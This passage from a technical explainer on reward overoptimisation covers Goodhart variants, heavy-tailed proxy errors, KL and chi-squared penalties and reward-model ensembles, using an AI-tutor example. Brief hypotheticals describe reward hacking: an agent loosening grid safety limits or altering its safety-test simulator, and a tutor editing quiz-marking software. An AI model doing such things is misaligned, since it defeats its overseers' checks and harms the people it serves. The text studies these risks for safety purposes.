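Moderate pressure mostly replaces answer 2 with answer 1, which is a real improvement. Answer 3 beats answer 1 by only 0.02 on the proxy, so that difference has little effect until the pressure is strong. Once λ drops below about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the untrained one, although the proxy reward has risen throughout.

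Gans argues that developers whose objectives may change should keep the model's outputs varied and select among them afterwards. That argument assumes the later selection uses the right objective. If the same flawed reward is used to select, overoptimisation returns. That reward picks answer 3 whenever it appears among the drafts, which happens about 8% of the time with 4 drafts and 87% of the time with 100.

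### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The errors in these examples were in the proxy from the start, but optimisation can also create new ones. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can weaken its relation to the goal.

The regressional form is the mildest. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, the highest scorers tend to be both good and lucky. A school that picks the best of 20 lesson plans by last term's marks will usually find that the winner does less well next term. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. But the winner is still likely to be better than an average plan, so the school probably gains from choosing it, though less than it expected.

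In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relation no longer holds. Suppose pupils who do 20 exercises a night learn more than those who do 5, and the developers fit a straight line to these results. An optimiser using that line would assign 200 exercises. The relation was always curved, but the ordinary range was too narrow to show it. In other cases the relation changes beyond some boundary, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

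The causal form arises when someone acts on the measure or its causes and breaks the connection with the goal. It has three versions:

- The goal and the measure share a cause. Two school tests may agree partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everybody in test-taking, scores on one test become a worse guide to scores on the other.
- The goal affects the measure through an intermediate step. Pupils who understand a topic finish their homework, so completed homework indicates understanding. If the tutor sets shorter homework, completion rises and understanding stays the same.
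- Someone changes the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the marks.

These can all occur even when the original relation was correctly identified. For example, the drugs in the heart-rhythm trial suppressed extra beats that had predicted death among untreated patients.

The adversarial form needs a second party with goals of its own. Pupils who notice that low quiz scores lead to easier homework may fail quizzes on purpose. Incentives can have the same effect, as in a story from colonial India that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A policy trained on a reward resembles the cobra breeders, because training favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that nobody considered when choosing the measure.

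The forms often occur together, but detecting each one requires different evidence. Repeating the measurement exposes lucky noise. Finding extremal errors requires labels from the extreme region. Causal errors show up only in experiments, because records of what people did before the optimisation can't reveal them. A developer can't predict the size of the loss from the classification alone, and needs a model of how the errors are distributed.

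### Light and heavy tails

The simplest such model treats the proxy M as the sum of the goal G and an error E that is independent of it:

M = G + E

Let both have an average of zero. If both are normally distributed, the expected goal of a candidate with proxy score m is

m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(E))

With equal variances, the expected goal is half the proxy score, so it keeps rising however hard the developers select. If the goal has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 candidates by proxy score has an expected goal of 1.25, and the best of 1,000 has 2.3. Selecting by the goal itself would give 1.8 and 3.2.

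The result changes if large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, and with a scale of 1, half of its values lie between −1 and 1. But about 6% are more than 10 away from zero, compared with practically none for a standard normal distribution. The table gives the expected goal for each kind of error.

| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, Cauchy error |
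|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With Cauchy errors, a candidate that scores 10 has a lower expected goal value than one that scores 2. An error above 10 occurs about once in 31 candidates, while a goal value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. A very high score therefore almost always comes from a large error and is weak evidence about the goal value. A moderate score could still plausibly come from a good candidate.

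El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this harmful pattern the strong form of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Thomas and Kwa examine what happens as the developers keep raising a cut-off on the proxy. If the error has heavy tails and the goal's tails are sufficiently lighter, the average goal value of the candidates above the cut-off eventually falls back to the average for all candidates.

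"Catastrophic" in that title means that selection loses all its benefit. As long as the errors are independent of the goal, a cut-off can't lower the average goal value, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass. At worst, the tutor would do no better than choosing lessons at random.

These results describe a limit that a real system may never approach. A tutor choosing among 16 drafts rarely encounters a one-in-a-million error, and scores on a scale from 0 to 100 can't have infinitely long tails. In practice, the risk therefore depends on how often an error is large compared with the real differences between candidates.

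### Errors that depend on the goal

The assumption of independence is hard to defend. If the tutor fills a lesson with questions copied from the next morning's quiz, the score is too high and the pupils learn less, because the copying takes up teaching time. The error then rises as learning falls, and optimising the score can do worse than choosing at random.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the independence assumption. It reports that when both the goal and the discrepancy have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the kind of effect optimisation has. For a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed discrepancy, it gives an example in which overoptimisation occurs, at a rate that depends on how heavy the tail is. This is only one example, but it suggests that the tails still matter without independence.

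The normal case shows what dependence can do. If the goal and the error are jointly normal with covariance c, each extra point of proxy score changes the expected goal by

(var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(E) + 2c)

Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is c. When c is 0, each extra point on the proxy raises the expected goal by 0.2. When c is −0.8, the gain is only about 0.06. When c is −1.5, each extra point lowers the expected goal by 0.25, so more selection on the proxy steadily worsens the result.

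Developers could easily discover that last problem, because the proxy and the goal would be negatively correlated even among ordinary outputs. In Gans's example, the overall correlation is strongly positive, and the relation reverses only for an answer the model gives 2% of the time. A single correlation can't distinguish such a proxy from a safe one, because the risk depends on how the error relates to quality among the highest-scoring outputs.

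### Features that the reward omits

Competition for a limited resource is a common source of negative dependence. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study a world with several features that a person values, such as speed, cost and safety, but the system's reward counts only some of them. The features draw on shared resources, so more of one generally means less of another.

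Suppose a tutor divides a pupil's 10 hours of algebra between calculation and reasoning. The true value of the split is √c + √r, where c and r are the hours spent on each, but the quiz rewards only calculation. An extra hour therefore adds more true value when spent on whichever skill the pupil has practised less.

| Hours on calculation | Hours on reasoning | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
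| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Too little time initially went to calculation, so training on the quiz helps at first. Training past the even split does harm, but the quiz gives the tutor no reason to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, continuing to optimise an incomplete reward drives the omitted features towards their lowest possible levels.

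How bad this is depends on the form of the true value. With √c + √r, the loss is limited. If the value were ln(c) + ln(r), it would fall without limit as the time for reasoning approached zero. If it were c + r, every division of the hours would be equally good, so omitting reasoning would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward makes the true value arbitrarily low. Their theorem concerns goods that people can't do without and that compete with whatever the reward counts, not every missing detail.

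They also analyse two remedies. In the first, the reward refers to the whole state of the world, for instance by requiring the system to leave omitted features unchanged. The tutor's developers could fix four hours for reasoning and let the tutor optimise the other six. In the second, a person revises the reward as the features change. When the hours are split five and five, a teacher could notice that reasoning is about to suffer and add it to the quiz. Both remedies depend on somebody recognising the omitted feature.

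### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any misspecified proxy is hackable when all policies are considered. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Two reward functions with essentially different weights point in different directions, so from almost any policy, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other.

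The argument needs a set of policies that allows small adjustments in every direction. A language model comes close to meeting this condition because its probabilities vary continuously. A short list of fixed policies does not meet it, and Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist for finite sets of policies.

The two rewards that ranked three outcomes identically but gave a coin toss different ranks illustrate the difference. They are unhackable if the tutor can only choose one of three fixed plans with those outcomes, and hackable if it can also choose between the plans at random.

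Restricting the tutor to a short list therefore reduces the number of candidates and also guarantees that some reward is unhackable for them. The quiz may not be such a reward, but eight approved plans form only 28 pairs, so the developers could check that the quiz and the yearly test agree on each.

### Whether a capable system would cause a catastrophe

A reversal between two policies can be trivial or disastrous. To tell these apart, Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance.

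The first is a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. It achieves nothing, but it also does little damage. The contemporary value is the average true reward of the best such policy.

In the second case, a fully capable system has an accurate model of how the world works and optimises an objective that contains no information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect it to rearrange the world into something terrible, because people would find almost all possible arrangements terrible. The primordial value is the average true reward under the best such objective. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that the analyst sets between the two values.

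Their example is an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it is rewarded for fewer outages, it might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns. If it also has to pass simulated safety tests, it might alter the simulator. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because either change would take considerable skill.

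### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues gives a lower limit on the information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p measures how likely it is that a capable system can bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

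For example, suppose the possible outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designers have to fix the objective before they know which. The system will then pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so the highest-scoring outcome in every group needs to be good. If one outcome in 100 is safe and the highest-scoring outcomes have to be safe half the time, D is about 2.3 bits. The objective needs at least 2.3 bits for each group, or 2,300 altogether.

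With a million groups, the total is 2.3 million bits. The designers would need over two million yes-or-no judgements if these were their only source of information. Collecting them would take a lot of human labour, but the information would fit in a file of about 290 kilobytes.

Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for the software agent. They suggest that describing one outcome, meaning everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than a full description needs. If one outcome in a billion is safe, 30 bits are enough to identify one, however long its full description is. The total reaches billions of terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

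Several assumptions also make the result more pessimistic. One is that each outcome's true reward is independent of the others, so learning that a blackout on Monday is bad reveals nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting outcomes within a known group share a reward, but argue that the number of groups could still be enormous. People's preferences seem to generalise across groups, however. For example, "Keep the hospitals supplied with power" rules out disasters in many groups at once.

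The theorem also assumes that preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. But people have spent centuries building power stations, hospitals and schools, so the futures that are easy to reach already reflect what they want. Finally, it assumes that the system finds the exact optimum of a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. The theorem does not cover a system that scores its actions directly or keeps learning what people want after deployment, which is why Marklund and colleagues recommend research on continued learning.

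The theorem explains why correcting one failure at a time may be inadequate for a highly capable system. Even if the designers exclude every disaster they have thought of, the system can still choose one they haven't. However, the theorem doesn't show that a real objective would lead to catastrophe.

### The claim that limited capability helps

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designers supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure give a higher average true reward than the contemporary value. The main condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, so that choosing between them can improve the result.

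In Gans's example, a λ of 0.035 would be such a level. But the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and level exist. It doesn't show whether a given proxy has such a level, how to find it, or how large the gain is. With a few bits of information, the gain might be tiny. Developers can't cite the theorem as evidence that their quiz is safe at moderate pressure, but they can reasonably take it as a reason to look for a moderate level instead of giving up on imperfect rewards.

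### A revised definition of catastrophe

In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call their earlier approach to the definition problematic. Whether the primordial value is catastrophic depends on what a capable system with an unrelated goal would do. That isn't obvious, and a definition that assumes the answer can't help settle the dispute.

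They replace both reference points. The baseline value is the true reward if nobody deploys the system at all. The orthogonal value is the true reward of a course of events that has no connection with people's preferences and comes from the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

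V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In the small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what people had gained or were going to gain, so its η is 0.5. A robot that breaks a vase falls just below the baseline, so its η is close to zero.

They test the idea on Minecraft, a computer game in which players build structures out of blocks. In their example, a player has spent a long time building a city. A short program can fill the world with random blocks or with empty air, and either would destroy the city. No program that short could describe a city, so the simplest course of events destroys everything the player built. This is still better than the worst case, a city designed to horrify its owner, which would also take a long program to describe.

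The argument about Minecraft is informal, and the orthogonal value depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues think any common language would give a similar result, but they can't rule out contrived ones that make a perfect city easy to describe. The definition also averages over the designers' uncertainty, so it applies to a way of building systems rather than to a single accident.

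The new definition describes failures better but adds no evidence about how likely they are. Comparing a trained policy with the baseline does show whether it leaves people better or worse off than before, which Marklund and colleagues point out hackability cannot show. For the tutor, the baseline is the yearly mark of pupils taught without it. A tutor that can only choose among eight lesson plans can bring marks below this baseline, but it cannot undo much of what the school has achieved.

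### Whether exploitation is a kind of overfitting

In the essay *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argues that overfitting and Goodhart's law are the same phenomenon. A model's score on its training data is a proxy for its performance on new data. Both improve at first, but later the training score keeps improving while performance on new data gets worse. He suggests that institutions could use engineers' remedies for overfitting, such as stopping early, adding noise and penalising complexity.

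The comparison between overfitting and Goodhart's law fits some cases very well. Errors in using a small sample to pick the best of 20 lesson plans are examples of both, as are the failures of the large spacecraft policies that Arumugam and colleagues optimised against a model learned from limited data.

The idea of overfitting fits a misspecified reward less well, because overfitting to a sample shrinks as the sample grows, while misspecification doesn't. The usual test for overfitting, which is to try the system on new data, also fails. In the earlier example, training raised the quiz average to 88 while the yearly average fell to 57. If the developers try that tutor on new pupils and give them the same kind of quiz, the average may be 88 again, because the tutor has learned how to raise quiz scores and that generalises to new pupils. The developers would see the problem only if they checked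 the yearly marks.

Greater capability may also have opposite effects on overfitting and on exploitation of a proxy. Very large neural networks often predict new data better than medium-sized ones, and Sohl-Dickstein lists greater capacity among the remedies for overfitting. But a more capable tutor with an unchanged quiz would probably find more ways to raise quiz scores without teaching. The tutor can also influence how pupils prepare for the quiz, whereas a fixed set of training data doesn't react to the model.

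Early stopping can limit both problems, so the borrowed remedies are worth trying. But the shared name can mislead developers into treating good results on fresh data as proof that the reward is sound.

### Four checks before a long training run

1. How large are the errors among the highest scores? A random audit of 400 outputs has only a 4% chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000. The developers should instead draw 10,000 outputs, let the proxy rank them, and ask experts to judge the top 50 and another 50 chosen at random. If the proxy overrates the top 50 by much more, selection is already concentrating its errors.

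2. Which valued features does the reward leave out, and do they compete with the ones it counts? Teachers can list what they would look for in a good lesson and mark whatever the quiz ignores. Features that take time, space or money away from quiz preparation are the most exposed. Each of these needs a term in the reward or a fixed minimum.

3. How many options will the optimiser try? A tutor that picks from eight plans is very unlikely to meet an error that affects one plan in 100,000. A language model trained for 500 steps on 1,000 outputs each will meet such an error about five times, and training will make the faulty output more common if it earns a high reward. The developers can shorten the list of options or check more of them.

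4. Can the system influence the measure? It might see the quiz questions, edit the software that marks them, or persuade pupils to prepare for the quiz instead of learning. If it can do any of these, good results on the first three checks offer little protection, since they cover the errors the proxy has now and the system could create new ones. The developers should then remove that influence, or choose a measure outside the system's reach, before they increase the optimisation pressure.

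## Setting a limit on optimisation

If these checks find errors that the policy could exploit during long training, the developers can still use the reward for a limited amount of optimisation. Marklund and colleagues proved that some moderate amount of optimisation helps, but they did not show how to find that amount. To find it, the developers need to know how the true reward changes as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

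### Two overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this change in language models. Like Razin and colleagues, they used a large reward model as the true reward. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy using best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Because the gold model could easily score any output, they could plot the true reward at every level of optimisation pressure.

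They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-16 therefore has a KL of 1.8, and best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9. The gain in gold reward over the reference policy followed one curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

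Here α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

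The gain peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

Suppose α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, β is 0.25 for both, and gains are measured in standard deviations of the gold reward.

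| d | KL | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 64 | out of reach | 0.64 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 147 drafts. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million drafts, it has lost the whole gain. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(1.4), or about 4.06.

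The formulas imply that a budget that is too small usually sacrifices less of the gain than one that is too large. Whatever α and β are, best-of-n achieves 75% of its peak gain at half the peak distance and none of it at twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the figures are 85% and 61%. Half the distance corresponds to a quarter of the KL divergence, so a cautious developer can set a KL budget well below the estimated optimum and still get most of the benefit.

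These curves average over many questions, and results for a single question can be erratic, so developers can't set a limit by reading a handful of outputs. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 drafts, an answer about a tornado from 100, and an answer about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole answer slightly above the sponge and the tornado answer far below both.

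### What changes the curves

Larger proxies could withstand more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the worked case, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the peak gain from 1.01 to 1.48 and moves the peak from a KL of about 16 to about 55.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

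Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This contrasts with Pan and colleagues' view that larger models put more pressure on a proxy, although two policy sizes are too few to settle the question.

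A KL budget chosen for reinforcement learning doesn't suit best-of-n, or vice versa, because reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same reward. A policy can also drift in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy or true reward. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. OpenAI reported that, in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. That figure comes from models of the GPT-3 generation, so developers shouldn't treat it as a general limit.

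The experiment also measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. If human labellers misjudge what they see, there is an additional gap between their labels and the true objective, which the curves don't include.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculate how much gain a given number of comparisons allows. They assume that the true rewards of possible outputs are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and that a random fraction p of all outputs is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

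σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The KL budget and the number of comparisons each limit the gain. Shifting a normal distribution upwards by δ produces a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²), and no other change raises the average more for the same divergence. A KL budget of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a new prompt. The labels contain no information about other outputs, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The best of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

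If the tutor's comparisons cover 100 topics equally and are useful only within their own topic, p is about 0.01.

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL budget | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.5σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the limit by only 37%.

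They also prove that, for large datasets, well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain within a constant factor of the limit. At p = 0.01, this result requires at least 80,000 comparisons. The limit still applies to a developer with 10,000, but the result doesn't guarantee that they can come close to it.

The theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls. In the proof that the limit is achievable, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the labels, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the average true reward. A trained reward model, however, can give high scores to bad outputs unlike any in its training data, which Gao and colleagues consider the main cause of the fall.

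Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 300 comparisons for each of 2 to 1,000 real chatbot prompts, giving 600 to 300,000 comparisons in total. They found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak when the labels contained no errors, and 95–96% when simulated rating errors changed about a third of the labels.

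For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M explained only 57% of the variance, while √(ln M) explained 99.2% and ln M explained 99.0%. ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy, but √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels were error-free. Either formula implies that each further gain requires many more comparisons than the last.

Aouad and colleagues used no human labels in their experiments, and they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a policy. The gold rewards also weren't exactly normally distributed. On each of the four prompts whose distributions they plotted, very low scores were more common than very high ones.

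### Why the two rewards rise together and then part

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall geometrically. Like the argument that almost any proxy is hackable, the paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function is then the direction in the space of these frequencies that increases the return fastest. The frequencies can't be negative and must be consistent with how the environment works, so the achievable ones form a solid with flat faces.

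Suppose a pupil has 10 hours a week for algebra and spends 2 on calculation and 2 on reasoning, leaving 6 unused. The proxy gives 2 points for an hour of calculation and 1 for an hour of reasoning, while the true reward gives 1 point for an hour of calculation and 2 for an hour of reasoning.

| Stage of training | Calculation | Reasoning | Idle | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
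| No idle time left | 8 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Highest proxy reward | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to turn idle time into calculation, which also raises the true reward. Once no idle time is left, the policy is on a face of the solid and can raise the proxy only by moving hours from reasoning to calculation, which lowers the true reward.

In general, both rewards rise at first if the angle between their directions is less than 90 degrees. Each time the policy reaches a new face, its path turns, and the true reward may start to fall. The turns also slow the proxy's rise. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as a signal to stop training. Let θ be the largest angle that the developers think possible between the proxy and the true reward. They should stop when

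proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour < sin θ × its greatest possible rate

In the example, the change in behaviour is the straight-line distance between two rows of hours. The first stage covers a distance of 8.5 and gains 12 proxy points, or 1.41 per unit, which is the greatest possible rate. The second covers 2.8 and gains 2 points, or 0.71 per unit, which is half the greatest rate. The actual angle between the two rewards, ignoring any part that no policy can affect, is 60 degrees, so the threshold is its sine, 0.87. Because half is below this threshold, the rule stops training when the idle time runs out, just as the true reward peaks. If the developers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34, and training would continue until the true reward had fallen to 10.

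The rule guards against a fall in any true reward within the chosen angle, so it often stops training too soon. If an hour of calculation were truly worth 2 points and an hour of reasoning 1.5, continuing would raise the true reward from 19 to 20, but the 60-degree rule would still stop training.

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small artificial environments and randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, though that figure is not an estimate for rewards that people design. The fall tended to be smaller with a lower discount factor, which is another possible advantage of a short horizon. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up about 10% of the true reward in random environments and about 44% in grid worlds with a cliff.

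To apply the rule, developers need a reliable upper limit on the angle θ and an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. In a large environment, this estimate can require many sampled runs and still be noisy. If developers can collect some true labels, they can use them to estimate θ, then collect more when they reach the stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a procedure that keeps improving the proxy in this way reaches the best policy, provided the upper limit on θ shrinks towards zero.

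### Where a KL penalty fails

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the KL penalty in the usual training objective had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given KL, but the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached. According to the paper, this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The KL penalty can fail completely when very large errors in the proxy reward are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward.

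Suppose one output in t³ scores above t on the proxy, for any t above 1. If a policy draws 1% of its outputs from those above 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by about 15, and its KL from the original policy is 0.15. If it instead draws 0.01% of its outputs from those above 100,000, the reward rises by the same amount with a KL of 0.0024. Almost all of its outputs are the same as before, so it is no more useful. If high scores were exponentially rare, with a fraction e⁻ᵗ of outputs above t, each change would add about 10 points and have a KL of about 10.

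The proof doesn't show that training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues also examined two public reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for text with an extremely high score, but a policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise its average score by less than 0.03. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the proxy. However, where large true rewards matter, as in stock trading, a cap has the same drawback as reward clipping in DQN.

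The KL penalty can be insufficient even when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Yet the gold reward fell in the OpenAI experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors also tended to be bad, though they can't rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models.

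### The chi-squared penalty

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ². Both depend on the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to that under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's outputs, and χ² is the average ratio over the same outputs, minus 1. An output that becomes 1,000 times as likely therefore adds far more to χ² than to KL. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² is about 100,000 for the first policy and 10 million for the second.

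Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's outputs. With both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The formula suggests a penalty of σ√(1 − r²) × √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. A higher correlation r therefore allows a weaker penalty.

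In Gans's example of three answers, the correlation is 0.88 and the average quality before training is 0.743. The table shows the guarantee applied to three of the policies calculated earlier.

| λ | KL | χ² | Guaranteed quality | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 23 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Between the first row and the last, KL roughly quadruples while χ² grows 25-fold, because the rare bad answer has become common. A developer who knew the correlation and the two standard deviations could use the guarantee to tell that the first two policies were safe and that the third might not be. The guarantee may be much looser in problems with more outputs.

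Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the penalty should apply to the situations a policy reaches, as well as to its choice of action in each. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy rewarded lower costs, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

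They tested the penalties in five tasks. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | True reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
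| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Grid world | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Every unpenalised policy did worse than its reference policy. The χ² penalty clearly helped in the glucose task and the grid world, but its advantage for the chatbot was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic task, the proxy omitted the political damage from restrictions, and no penalised policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

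These results probably overstate how well all the penalties work, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward for each method. A developer would need true labels to choose that strength. The χ² penalty on situations also requires training a second network to estimate the divergence, which can't be calculated directly.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust outputs that receive widely different scores. Suppose three models score an ordinary lesson 70, 71 and 72, and score a lesson that exploits an error in one model 95, 62 and 64. The second lesson has a higher average (73.7 compared with 71) but a lower minimum (62 compared with 70), so a tutor that ranks lessons by their lowest score chooses the ordinary one.

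*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared this worst-case score with the plain average and with an average that was lowered when the models disagreed. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 drafts, neither of the two cautious scores led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

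Training and running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less, in which three small scoring layers share one large model. With a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this ensemble reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If the trainee teachers who labelled the lessons all preferred drill, every reward model trained on their choices would probably score drill higher too, and the minimum score would be as misleading as the average. Ensembles are therefore more useful against errors from limited data than against a bias in the labels. To address that bias, the developers need labels from someone else.

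### Setting a budget and revising it

The tutor's developers could combine these results as follows:

1. Reserve some judgements by experienced teachers, and don't train the reward model on them.

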